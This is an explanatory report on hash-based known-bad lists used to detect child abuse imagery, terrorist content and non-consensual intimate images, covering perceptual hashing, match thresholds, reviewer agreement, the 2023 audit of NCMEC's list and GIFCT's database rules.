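# Known-bad reference databases in automated content safety: how they go wrong and who checks them

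## What is a known-bad list, and how does a computer match a file to it?

A known-bad list is a collection of fingerprints or examples of material that people have already judged harmful. Online platforms use these lists to automatically recognise the material when somebody posts it again. The lists mainly cover child sexual abuse material (CSAM), terrorist propaganda, and intimate pictures shared without the consent of the person in them. Most lists contain hashes, which are short strings that a program computes from files, rather than the pictures themselves. To check a new upload, the platform computes its hash and looks for the same hash, or a close one, on the list.

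Platforms match files against lists mainly because of the volume of uploads. When Microsoft launched a cloud version of its matching tool PhotoDNA in the mid-2010s, it estimated that about 720,000 of the 1.8 billion pictures uploaded each day, or one in 2,500, were illegal images of children. Much of that material has been identified before. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives platforms' reports of abuse images, and its *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* cites a Google estimate that about 90% of the imagery Google reports is already known. Comparing hashes spares moderators from looking at the same pictures again. It also lets companies share their findings, since a firm can share a hash where sharing the picture might be a crime.

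*Understanding CSAM detection* (2026), by the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, explains that hash matching cannot detect abuse images that nobody has yet hashed, so companies may add classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise a type of image.

### The main lists

NCMEC runs a CSAM hash list that many platforms rely on. In *Protecting Kids From Abuse*, Chaudhuri, Wimmer and colleagues describe how NCMEC's analysts review the files that reach them, label each by type of content and the child's estimated age range, and then hash it. NCMEC received 62.9 million files in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK body that assesses reports of CSAM, runs its own hash list.

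The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body founded in 2017, runs a database through which its member companies share hashes of terrorist content. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist use of their services, also offers a hash bank. StopNCII holds hashes supplied by victims of intimate image abuse.

Large companies also keep private lists. Meta calls its lists banks and ties each to a particular rule, such as its ban on praising criminal organisations. AI companies have a counterpart called an exemplar set, a collection of example prompts or texts that they use to train a safety filter or to compare with new inputs.

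### Exact hashes and approximate ones

A hash function turns a file into a hash and always gives the same hash for the same file. The two families of hash function in use otherwise behave in opposite ways.

A cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-256, converts a file into a string that changes entirely if even one pixel changes, a property called the avalanche effect. If two files have the same cryptographic hash, a platform can treat them as the same file with negligible risk of error. However, *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, notes that some of these functions are prone to collisions, in which two different files share a hash. MD5, which is still common on known-bad lists, is one of them.

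This strictness is a drawback because resizing an image or making a small mark on it gives it a new cryptographic hash. By 2009, NCMEC was seeing the same abuse images circulate repeatedly, and people could alter them in these ways to avoid a match. Microsoft and Dartmouth College began developing PhotoDNA that year to address this. It converts an image to greyscale, divides it into a grid and assigns a number to each square, so small changes to the image change the numbers only slightly.

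That is the idea of a perceptual hash, a hash that stays similar when an image looks similar. Ofcom's paper works through a simplified version. Turn the picture grey and shrink it. Cut it into a grid of five squares by five. Average the shade within each square, and write 1 or 0 according to whether that square is lighter or darker than the average of all 25. Read off row by row, Ofcom's sample picture gives:

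`01000 01010 01010 01111 11011`

Those digits roughly map the light and dark areas of a picture, without identifying what it shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Because this kind of hash describes the whole frame, it also cannot pick out a person or object that appears in two otherwise different pictures.

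Working systems use longer hashes. Meta's PDQ, which the company has used since the 2010s and released free of charge in 2019, summarises an image as a pattern of waves and stores the result in 256 binary digits, or 32 bytes. Ten million PDQ hashes take up about 320 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. PDQ also gives each image a quality score to identify pictures with few features, such as those with a largely blank background, because their hashes are more likely to coincide with those of other pictures.

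PhotoDNA for Video, which Microsoft released in 2018, extends matching to video by taking still frames and hashing each one. YouTube engineers built CSAI Match for abuse videos in 2014. In *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, Davis and Rosen (2019) announced PDQ and the video-matching algorithm TMK+PDQF, and credited TMK+PDQF to Facebook's AI researchers and academics at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia. Apple developed NeuralHash, a perceptual image hash based on a neural network, but dropped its plan to use it after criticism.

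Platforms use both cryptographic and perceptual hashes because each covers a weakness of the other. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) explains GIFCT's reasons for using both in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of matches that are correct, and recall is the share of listed material, including altered copies, that the system catches. Cryptographic hashes have very high precision but low recall, and are quick to compute and search. Perceptual hashes catch more variants but lose some precision and take more computing power. By 2023 GIFCT had expanded its database beyond pictures and was also hashing the text of attackers' manifestos in PDF form, with a function that gives similar strings for similar passages.

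### Counting the differences

Comparing cryptographic hashes is trivial because the computer only checks whether two strings are identical, but with perceptual hashes someone has to decide how close two strings must be to count as a match. The usual measure of closeness is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the strings differ.

Take Ofcom's string as the listed entry, and suppose that a user uploads a recompressed copy of the picture:

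Entry: `01000 01010 01010 01111 11011`

Upload: `01000 01110 01010 01111 11001`

The strings differ at the eighth and twenty-fourth digits, so the distance is 2. If the operator has set the match threshold at 3, any distance of 3 or less counts as a match, so the system declares one. The next example adds two more invented uploads (a heavily edited copy of the listed picture and an unrelated photograph) and loosens the threshold from 3 to 6.

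| Upload | Hash | Distance from entry | Threshold 3 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompressed copy | `01000 01110 01010 01111 11001` | 2 | match | match |
| Heavily edited copy | `01100 00010 01011 01101 10111` | 6 | missed match | match |
| Unrelated photograph | `01001 11010 01110 00111 11010` | 5 | no match | false match |

The looser setting catches the edited copy but also flags the unrelated photograph. No setting gets all three right, because the unrelated photograph is closer to the entry than the edited copy is. A threshold of 5 is the worst choice here, since it misses the edited copy and flags the unrelated photograph.

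An upload x matches if the list contains at least one entry e for which d(h(x), e) ≤ t, where h(x) is the hash of x, d is the distance between two hashes and t is the threshold. When t = 0, only identical hashes match.

A small increase in t can produce many more false matches. There are about 33.6 million possible strings of 25 binary digits. Of these, 2,626 differ from any given entry in at most 3 places, and 245,506 differ in at most 6. If the hashes of unrelated pictures fell at random, about one in 12,800 would match the entry when t is 3, and about one in 137 when t is 6. The platform compares each upload with every entry, so a longer list gives each harmless upload more chances to match.

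Longer hashes leave much more room to tell copies from different images. In a PDQ example from Cole's *Similarity at scale* (2026), a compressed copy differed from the original in 2 of the 256 digits and a resized copy in 10. A different image differed in 120, close to the 128 expected of two random strings. The PDQ specification, as quoted in a package's documentation on pkg.go.dev, recommends a match threshold of 31 or fewer differing digits. Two random strings would almost never be that close, but pictures are not random. Unrelated pictures can match because they share the features that the function measures, even if they look quite different to a person.

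Operators therefore have to choose a threshold knowing that the distances for altered copies and unrelated images overlap. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, identifies that overlap as the source of both false and missed matches, and argues that the problem arises partly because the Hamming distance counts differences but ignores their positions. In one of McKeown's examples, two pairs of 16-digit strings both have a distance of 8, although the differences are bunched at the start in one pair and scattered in the other. A measure that used position might separate copies from unrelated images better, but the Hamming distance is still the usual measure.

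No single match threshold is correct everywhere. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, a study of the function under normal use, leaves the choice to those who deploy it. In the UK, the regulator Ofcom's draft consolidated code of June 2026 asks platforms that match for CSAM to consider how much of it their service is likely to carry, what proportion of matches prove false, and how to minimise false reports to the police. It also asks them to review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how they decided on it.

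### What follows a match

The operator of a matching system decides what happens when a file matches. The chat service Kik, an early user of PhotoDNA's cloud version, checked profile photos as users uploaded them. When a photo matched, Kik removed it, reported it to law enforcement and closed the account. According to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, Meta can program a bank to delete matching posts, cover them with a warning screen, or ignore them if the bank holds content already judged acceptable. Meta can also set a bank to check only new uploads or to search existing posts too, so that a new entry also affects old posts.

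Smaller companies can get much of this ready-made. Clegg (2022), in *Meta Launches New Content Moderation Tool as It Takes Chair of Counter-Terrorism NGO*, announced Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, free software that finds copies of listed images and videos. According to its developers' *Goals and non-goals*, the software is meant to fetch lists from outside bodies, start matching a new entry within ten minutes, and stop matching an entry within ten minutes of an operator switching it off. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)* guide describes how the tool is used in Coop, an open-source moderation system. Coop can use NCMEC's list, Tech Against Terrorism's bank and the platform's own banks, and the operator writes rules that queue matches for human review.

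Systems differ most in how they use human review. GIFCT's members are meant to examine a match against their own rules before they act, and they can record in the shared database whether they agree with the entry. Other systems act before anyone reviews the match. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends that people review more matches when the matching is looser or when it is less certain that anyone verified the entries. A harmful picture may stay up while it awaits review, and the guidance accepts less review where a platform has good reason to trust its matches.

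A matched file can reach the police before anyone opens it, as happened in 2015. Google's system detected that a user named Wilson had attached four files to emails, and that they were the same as images Google employees had earlier viewed and classified as child pornography. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), nobody at Google opened the attachments before the company reported them to NCMEC, which forwarded them, also unopened, to a police task force in San Diego. An officer there was the first to look at them, and then applied for search warrants. As far as the court record shows, Google had kept only the hashes of the earlier images, so it had no originals to compare with the new files.

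Until the officer looked, the accusation rested on a judgement that Google employees had made earlier about other copies, and on the reliability of the comparison. In general, an entry in a known-bad list stores a past decision, and the software applies that decision to every later match without a new examination of the content. This saves thousands of reviews when the decision was sound, but it also repeats any mistake across every match, which is why the Oversight Board warned that Meta's banks "can amplify the impact of incorrect decisions".

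How much of this a company must do depends on where it operates. US law requires companies to report CSAM once they become aware of it but not to search for it. Of the more than 1,900 services registered with NCMEC's reporting system in 2024, only 296 sent any reports. In the UK, the regulator's codes call on high-risk services, including small file-hosting sites, to use hash matching, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act*. In the EU, the question has been whether platforms may scan at all. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* reported in 2026 that the Council of the EU would reinstate the legal exemption that permits voluntary detection until 3 April 2028, and that the exemption would not cover certain end-to-end encrypted messages.

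### How the arrangement fails

A wrong entry is an item that should not be on the list under the list's own rules. A reviewer may have misjudged a picture, pressed the wrong button or misread the rule. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the computer is correctly matching files to an item that shouldn't be listed. A stricter threshold only limits the errors to closer copies of that item. Outsiders can seldom discover a wrong entry, because the digits stored in the list reveal little about the original picture. Ofcom points out that if the picture is illegal to possess, it may be impossible to establish why anyone added it.

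A false match is a match between a listed item and an unrelated file. The list entry may be correct and the error lies in the comparison, as with the unrelated photograph in the table. False matches can happen by accident. Ofcom reproduces two ordinary, unaltered photographs that look nothing alike but have the same NeuralHash. Someone can also cause a false match deliberately by altering a file so that its hash collides with another file's. Researchers have done this in the laboratory, but Ofcom noted in 2022 that there was little evidence on how well such attacks would scale against systems in actual use. A person who opens the file will usually spot a false match at once, but may well let a wrong entry pass, because the upload really is the listed picture and has already been classified as known-bad.

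A missed match is harmful material that passes because it is not on the platform's list, or because the system fails to recognise it. This can happen when the material is new, when a copy has been altered beyond the matching threshold, or when the platform's list is out of date. The system's own records don't show these errors, because a file without a match triggers no action. To find them, a platform has to examine material that its software let through. Ofcom's draft guidance suggests starting with users' reports, complaints and samples of undetected content.

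## Who decides what goes on the lists of abuse images, and how many entries are wrong?

Staff at NCMEC and the IWF decide what goes on the two main lists of abuse images by looking at files and grading them. In 2023 NCMEC let an outside company re-check its list, and the company disputed 59 of 538,922 files, about one in 9,000. This is good evidence that wrong entries were rare at the time. Other lists have had no such check, and some hold hashes of pictures that the operator has never seen.

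### From a reported file to an entry

Companies and members of the public send files to NCMEC through its reporting system, the CyberTipline. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies' reports that year contained 29.4 million images, 13.9 million of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 7.3 million of them unique. Police forces also send NCMEC material seized from suspects, partly to find out whether anyone has already identified the children in it. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), NCMEC told a US Senate subcommittee that police had submitted more than 465 million images and videos and had identified more than 36,000 children. Until early 2026 officers had to copy the files to a drive and post it. They can now upload them, and NCMEC expects submissions to rise sharply.

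NCMEC's analysts label the files it receives, but a file goes on the list only after they have reviewed it at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM. By the end of 2025 they had labelled more than 77.1 million files, while NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Each listed file has at least one hash, and some have several in different formats, so the list covers far fewer files than the analysts have labelled. NCMEC does not say in its report whether a different person does each review, or whether later reviewers can see earlier decisions.

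The legal test is the US federal definition of child pornography, which broadly covers visual depictions of someone under 18 in sexually explicit conduct. Some pictures of known victims do not meet this definition. NCMEC classes these as "exploitative" and can ask a platform to remove them, but removal depends on the platform's own terms of service.

IWF analysts find abuse imagery, and assessors look at all of it and grade its severity using three categories from UK sentencing guidelines. A separate quality assurance team reviews their assessments, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The IWF does not state there how many people must agree on an image. Its hardest cases include older teenagers, because an assessor often can't tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19. In these cases, the IWF uses the Child Abuse Image Database, a UK Home Office system with information about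 victims whom police have already identified.

The IWF assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 led to CSAM, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, so nearly a third did not. Staff also assessed 514,831 individual images and videos that year and added 317,101 of them to the list, which then held 3,224,085 hashes. They reviewed the other 197,730 for quality assurance or to add and refine details, but the IWF gives no figure for how many of those reviews led to a correction.

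### Pooling lists under different laws

Since December 2019, companies have been able to get the IWF's PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform. The IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* (2019) gives a combined total of more than 3.5 million hashes, when the IWF's own list had about 420,000. Companies that use the platform rely on decisions that people in two countries made under two sets of laws.

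A drawing can be a correct entry on one list and a wrong entry on another, because the laws behind the lists can differ. The IWF's list includes 8,988 "prohibited" images, a UK legal category for pictures that are not photographs, such as drawings. The auditors of NCMEC's list objected to five cartoons because the US federal definition did not cover them.

The IWF records enough detail about each image to classify it under the laws of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and under the Interpol Baseline standard. To meet the Baseline, an image must show a real child who appears to be under 13 and satisfy strict conditions on its content. The IWF describes such material as illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. A company that wanted only the least disputable entries could match against Baseline images alone, but it would miss abuse images of teenagers.

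Hotlines, the national organisations that take reports of CSAM from the public, divide the work by location. Their association, INHOPE, runs a database through which hotlines and Interpol exchange the web addresses of suspected material. The hotline in the country that hosts the material can then check it, according to *A record number of two and a half million URLs*, a notice from NMHH, Hungary's media authority. INHOPE's *Annual Report* counted 4,781,125 records of suspected material in 2025, up from 1,055,210 the year before. Somebody has to verify the material before it goes on a hash list.

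Companies also contribute hashes. Google hashes abuse images that it finds for the first time, and its *Transparency Report* counts the hashes it has passed to NCMEC's database.

Pooling spreads any mistake to everyone who uses the pool. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) call this a "data cascade", in which an early data error causes more errors downstream, and study how reviewers try to prevent it.

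### What a third reviewer catches, and what it costs

The usual safeguard is triple verification, in which three trained reviewers must independently agree before an item goes on a list. To find out how widely it applies, Rottier and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed 14 people from seven organisations, but NCMEC did not respond to their invitation. Five of the organisations manage hash databases, one of them for terrorist content, and the researchers anonymised these five as A to E.

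| Organisation | Reviews before listing | Can reviewers see earlier decisions? | Size of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three identical decisions | No | 2 to 10 million |
| B | No set number; members add entries themselves | Not specified | 2 to 10 million |
| C | Three | Yes | Under 500,000 |
| D | One, two, three or more, depending on the image | In some cases | 2 to 10 million |
| E | Two (formerly three) | Yes | Over 10 million |

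Organisation E has the largest list and the lightest fixed review requirement. It dropped the third review after an internal evaluation found that this review added little. Organisation D sends ambiguous images, especially those of people who may be 14 or older, to several reviewers and may accept a single reviewer's decision for other images.

The researchers then ran an experiment with the Dutch National Police. One police expert had already classified 2,031 images and videos as CSAM, animal pornography or "other". Two more experts, who do this work daily, classified the same files. They classified about half of them blind, without seeing earlier votes, and the rest with the votes visible.

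The reviewers, working blind, agreed on 89.4% of files. Some of that agreement was due to chance, because two people will often choose the same category if most files belong in it. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The blind reviewers' kappa was 0.670, which implies that they would have agreed on about 68% of files by chance and achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over that. Kappa was higher for videos (0.812) than for images (0.601), probably because a video gives reviewers more information.

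When reviewers could see each other's votes, agreement rose to 97.1% and kappa to 0.893. This does not show that their judgement improved. One reviewer admitted checking colleagues' answers in doubtful cases, and Rottier and colleagues warn that visible votes may hide uncertainty. The two halves of the experiment also used different files, which may explain part of the increase.

Rottier and colleagues could examine the effect of a third reviewer only in the half of the files with visible votes. At least one of the three reviewers dissented on 8.4% of those files. They discuss this as a false positive rate of 8%, but it measures all disagreement. It includes files on which the first two reviewers already differed, and may include files that two reviewers rejected and one wanted to list. The share that would have become wrong entries under a two-reviewer rule must therefore be smaller, and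 the study does not isolate it. The police had also picked the files for variety, so they were not a random sample of what a reviewer sees. However, the study had no standard of truth beyond the votes, so a mistake that all three reviewers made would have counted as a correct answer.

When the two reviewers later discussed 49 disputed files, they most often traced their disagreements to images that were part of a series. Under Dutch case law, an image that shows nothing illegal by itself can count as CSAM if at least one item in its set shows explicit abuse. A reviewer who recognised the set would therefore list an image that the other would reject. An outsider who later checks the list and sees only that image may take it for a mistake, and under another country's law it could be one.

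The reviewers mentioned age almost as often. When they could not be sure that someone was a minor, they tended to choose "other", though they differed on when to do so. This habit reduces wrong entries but leaves some real abuse images off the list.

All 14 interviewees spoke of the psychological strain of the work, which a third review increases because one more person has to see each image. Thirteen mentioned the volume. One police reviewer reported reviewing 120,000 images the previous day, about four a second over an eight-hour shift, and thought they had probably missed some. A third review does catch simple mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, but seven interviewees favoured two reviews in future and seven favoured three.

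Rottier and colleagues recommend three blind reviews for material that may become evidence in a criminal case. For hashes used in automatic removal, they think two reviews are usually enough, provided that reviewers can refer uncertain items to more colleagues. This seems sensible for obvious cases, but less so for lists whose matches can lead a platform to report a user to the police, because a hash meant for removal can then lead to a criminal case.

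### The 2023 audit of NCMEC's list

NCMEC invited bids for the audit in April 2023 and chose Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large corporations. Concentrix donated the work, which NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024) valued at $300,000. NCMEC wanted to verify the entries and hoped the result would encourage more companies to use the list.

In a letter to NCMEC, Concentrix (2024) reported the findings of its audit of every unique file on the list, 325,885 videos and 213,037 images. Nine moderators reviewed the files at an NCMEC office in Rochester, New York, between 16 October and 8 December 2023, and agreed or disagreed with NCMEC's judgement that each file met the federal definition. Each file received two independent reviews. NCMEC trained the moderators to use its review system but gave no direction once the audit began. They spent about 40% to 65% of their working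 week looking at content, with regular breaks to protect their wellbeing and keep them alert.

They raised 59 exceptions:

| What the moderators found | Files |
|---|---|
| Did not meet the federal definition | 50 |
| Cartoon or anime that did not meet the federal definition | 5 |
| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
| Sexual content in which they could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult | 2 |
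| Total | 59 |

NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 in less than five business days. Only 55 were clearly wrong under the list's own rules, about one in 9,800. The damaged videos may have been correct when NCMEC listed them, and nobody could settle the two cases of uncertain age. Concentrix rounded the share of files that passed to 99.99%.

Judging by the published figures, the average review lasted roughly 3.8 to 6.3 seconds. Two reviews of each of the 538,922 files make 1,077,844 reviews. If all nine moderators worked eight-hour days, five days a week, for all eight weeks, they worked 2,880 hours and spent between 1,152 and 1,872 of them looking at content. Any holiday or sick day would make the average shorter.

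Three-fifths of the files were videos. Even if the moderators had spent only one second on each image, they would have had an average of about six to ten seconds for each video, too little to watch many to the end at normal speed unless the clips were very short. Concentrix did not describe how the review system displayed videos, and moderators may have worked from stills. A few seconds is probably enough to confirm an obvious case, but it is not much time to decide whether somebody is 17 or 18, the sort of question that divided the Dutch reviewers.

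The moderators also knew NCMEC's decision on each file before they agreed or disagreed with it, so the audit was closer to the half of the Dutch experiment with visible votes than to the blind half. Someone who has confirmed several thousand entries in a row may also miss a rare wrong one. Concentrix did not report how often its two reviewers disagreed with each other, or how it settled those cases. That rate would have helped in comparing the audit with the Dutch experiment, where blind reviewers disagreed on about a tenth of their files, while the auditors disputed about a hundredth of one per cent. Most of the gap surely comes from the material, since the Dutch files included many that did not belong on any list and NCMEC's had already passed three reviews, but some of it may come from the auditors' expectations.

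Even with these reservations, the audit is unlikely to have missed errors on a large scale. If one file in a hundred had been an ordinary family photograph, the moderators would have seen more than 5,000 such photographs, each of them twice, and would have noticed. The audit is much weaker evidence about borderline files.

The 99.99% figure is also narrow in scope. Concentrix judged the files and did not report recalculating their hashes, so it would not have found an entry whose hash came from a different file. The audit did not test how often a listed hash matches an unrelated picture, or how much abuse material was missing from the list. It also did not cover the IWF's hashes, which companies can get through the same platform.

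The audit also covered only what was on the list at the time. The Tech Coalition runs a project to convert NCMEC's known videos into hash formats that Google and Meta can use. *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* gives a total of more than 784,000 videos by the end of 2025. If all of those were on the list, and each was counted once, more than half were added after the audit. NCMEC does not appear to have published a later one. The error rate was very low in 2023 and may well have stayed that way, but no outsider has publicly checked.

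### One harmless photograph among five matches

Neal Krawetz, who used several lists, reported a much worse result. He runs FotoForensics, a website that analyses uploaded photographs, and he reports the abuse images people send to it. In 2020 he was the 40th most frequent of 168 reporters to NCMEC, according to OSnews' *one bad apple*. In an August 2021 blog post, *One Bad Apple*, Krawetz wrote that he had been checking uploads against about three million cryptographic hashes for six years. Five files had matched, and one of them was a picture of a fully clothed man holding a monkey.

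An accidental match between cryptographic hashes is very unlikely, so the most likely explanation is a wrong entry. Krawetz did not identify which source it came from. About 20,000 of the hashes came from NCMEC and the rest from other law enforcement sources, which are the more likely origin by numbers alone. The account also rests on his word, as he did not publish the picture.

From one error in five matches, Krawetz suggested that about 20% of the hashes were probably misclassified. The evidence can't support that estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate among matches runs from about 0.5% to 72%, and matches are not a random sample of entries. People can post a harmless picture openly, and it may spread widely, whereas a listed abuse image seldom turns up on a small public website. If a list of three million entries had 300 wrong ones, about the rate Concentrix found,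 and each wrong entry were 2,500 times as likely as a correct one to appear in an upload, wrong entries would account for a fifth of all matches.

The two results are compatible because an audit that counts every entry equally can find almost no errors even when many of a particular website's matches are to wrongly listed files. Platforms could measure the error rate among their matches by recording how often a person who opens a matched file finds that it should not have been listed. Concentrix could not measure that rate from the list alone.

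### Lists whose operator never sees the image

Two services let the person in the picture choose the entry. StopNCII, which the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline launched in 2021, is for adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share. NCMEC's Take It Down, launched in 2022, covers nude or sexual images taken before the person turned 18. The user selects a file, the service computes a hash on the user's phone or computer, and only the hash leaves the device. The operator passes the hash to participating platforms, which look for matching uploads.

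NCMEC received more than 130,000 submissions to Take It Down in 2025, covering more than 273,000 images and videos. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that it received about 166,000 hashes in 2024.

The user gains a lot of privacy. A teenager being blackmailed does not have to show the picture to a stranger, and there is no central collection of images to steal, although how much a hash itself reveals is disputed. The user can also act before the picture appears anywhere, because the platforms will already have its hash if somebody tries to post it.

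When a user submits only a hash, neither NCMEC nor StopNCII can tell whether the file shows what the user claims, or whether the user is the person in it. Users might choose the wrong file by accident, or submit a picture they simply want taken down. An audit like Concentrix's is impossible because the operators have no files to look at. Ofcom names the need to trust the integrity of databases as a limitation of perceptual hashing, and these lists also require trusting everyone who submits a hash.

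Platforms get the first chance to catch a mistake when they find a match, because they then have the uploaded file. Companies that participate in StopNCII are supposed to remove a matching picture if it breaks their own rules on intimate images, so they have to assess it first. Reviewers can see whether a picture is intimate but often can't tell whether the person in it consented, and an adult's picture may be lawful in one post and abusive in another. Neither operator appears to publish how often platforms reject a match.

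Platforms join both services voluntarily, but the US Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, is mandatory. President Trump signed it in May 2025. According to the *2025 Gratitude Report* from NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the act, the law makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Platforms had a year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to provide a way for the person depicted, or someone acting for them, to identify a post and request its removal. The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request, which must include a signature, contact details and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

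The Act doesn't require a platform to use hashes from StopNCII or Take It Down. A request under the Act points the platform to the post itself, which those services can't do, so a moderator can look at it before acting. The incentives still favour removal, because a platform that ignores a valid request risks action by the Federal Trade Commission, while the Act protects one that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. The Act contains no procedure for the person who posted the picture to object.

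A platform has to keep a record of the removed picture, such as a hash, to find identical copies. If the removal request was mistaken, that record adds a wrong entry to a private list, and nobody outside the company is likely to find it.

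## Why are lists of terrorist content harder to keep accurate?

Whether a clip belongs on a list of terrorist content depends on who made it and why, which the clip itself does not always show. Analysts who list abuse images mostly have to judge what a picture shows and how old the person in it is, and their answer holds whoever posts the picture next. With terrorist material, the answer can change depending on who posts it and why. Suppose an armed group films itself killing prisoners. The video is propaganda when the group posts it to attract recruits, news when a broadcaster shows part of it, and evidence when a prosecutor uses it to identify the killers. All three may use the same frames, which then have the same or very similar hashes, so a hash match can't show why somebody posted the file.

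Tech Against Terrorism says it has to verify its hash list so carefully because of this dependence on context. Terrorist groups also release material irregularly and through channels they control, which makes it hard to collect systematically.

Governments also disagree about what terrorism is. GIFCT's *The Definitions and Legislation Project*, a guide for companies, covers official definitions that sometimes conflict and warns of the risks of relying only on governments' lists of banned groups. GIFCT's own database began with such a list.

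### From banned groups to types of behaviour

The companies that founded the database needed a rule they could all accept, so they agreed that a member could add the hash of a picture or video if the member had removed it as terrorist content and its producer was on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. Nearly all the hashes related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State or other groups that the UN had designated as terrorist, according to an assessment of the rules by GIFCT (2021). This kept review fairly simple, because a reviewer who knew the producer could check the list.

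The rule also left out a great deal, including the manifestos published by the attackers who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 and by those who attacked two mosques in Christchurch and a Walmart in El Paso in 2019. In mid-2021, none of these documents qualified for the database because their writers were on no UN list. The database also accepted only pictures and videos, while manifestos mostly circulate as PDFs. The El Paso attacker had cited the Christchurch manifesto as an inspiration.

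GIFCT first went beyond the UN list in March 2019, when the Christchurch attacker livestreamed the shootings. It created a separate label for hashes of his material, and a month later drew up a procedure for future attacks. Members could share hashes if a real attack had taken place, somebody had recorded or livestreamed it, the footage showed murder or attempted murder, and it was spreading on members' services or seemed certain to. Under the current version, GIFCT's Operating Board must first formally decide to allow sharing, and the footage must come from the attacker or an accomplice, not a bystander. By the end of 2025, GIFCT had opened hash sharing for 13 attacks.

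After the 2021 assessment, GIFCT also began to list attackers' manifestos, PDFs with a violent group's branding, and links to pages that host listed material. It stopped requiring every entry to be tied to a government list and began to accept some material because of what it does, such as glorifying an attack. GIFCT (2022) set three minimum conditions for accepting material on this basis. The producer must not be a government body. The content must carry a recognisable mark of a violent movement, such as a logo, slogan or code. Hatred must be central to the movement's ideology.

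These conditions cover more material than the UN list did, but they require more judgment from reviewers. A reviewer has to decide whether hatred is central to a movement's beliefs, and whether a coded slogan signals support or appears in a post that mocks it. The conditions also exclude governments, so footage of soldiers killing prisoners does not qualify under them if the soldiers' own army released it, however closely it resembles a terrorist group's video. Attackers with no ideology are another poor fit. GIFCT (2026) reported that its research arm had briefed members that year on "nihilistic violent extremism". With no emblem or hate-based ideology, such attackers could probably have their material added to the database only as attack footage.

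### What the database holds

GIFCT's report for 2024 and GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), published on 21 May 2026, give these figures:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| Distinct images | 330,000 | 329,000 |
| Distinct videos | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Distinct texts | 200 | 200 |
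| Hashes with a behaviour label | 91% | 92% |
| Hashes with an incident label (footage of a particular attack) | 13% | 13% |

Some hashes have both kinds of label, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The behaviour labels divide as follows:

| Behaviour label | Share at end of 2024 | Share at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.94% | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence | 16.65% | 16.02% |
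| Recruitment and instruction | 5.27% | 6.29% |
| Imminent credible threat | 2.14% | 2.07% |

The average item has about six hashes. During 2025 the database gained about 123,500 hashes, but the number of distinct items stayed the same, so members must have mostly added more hashes of material already there, or added new items while removing old ones. Before that the collection had grown, from about 320,000 distinct items in July 2021 to about 370,000 when Thorley described it in March 2023.

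A single event can add a large number of hashes to the database. The killing of a man in Udaipur, India, in June 2022, which the attackers filmed, accounts for 119,764 hashes, about one in twenty, and the Christchurch attack for another 90,772. Members can also add hashes quickly. After a livestreamed stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow, on 16 December 2025, they added 6,652 in about two weeks. The procedure is meant to be fast because copies spread fastest in the first days, but this leaves reviewers little time to separate the attacker's own footage from news reports that reuse it.

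The glorification label relies most on interpretation. GIFCT defined it in 2021 as content that praises, condones or celebrates an attack afterwards, and about 1.7 million hashes now have it. A reviewer can see violence in a frame but has to infer praise from words, music, symbols and knowledge of the group. The original rule reduces the risk of mislabelling, since a video that Islamic State produced to celebrate its own attack is easy to classify. Cases are harder when a reviewer has to identify the producer from the content alone.

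### Who checks an entry after a member adds it?

A member that finds terrorist content on its service computes the hash and adds it to the database with labels but no user data. GIFCT can add hashes too. It does not hold any of the content. Other members are meant to review any match under their own rules, but GIFCT does not dictate how they use the hashes, so some may check matches much more carefully than others. GIFCT's 2025 report names 23 services that use the database or are connecting to it, several of them owned by the same companies.

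Members seldom record whether they agree with an entry. GIFCT reported that about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025, the same share as a year earlier, and that the vast majority of it was agreement. Those roughly 48,000 hashes represent at most about 12% of the items, because several hashes can belong to the same item. For the other hashes, the database records only the opinion of whoever added them.

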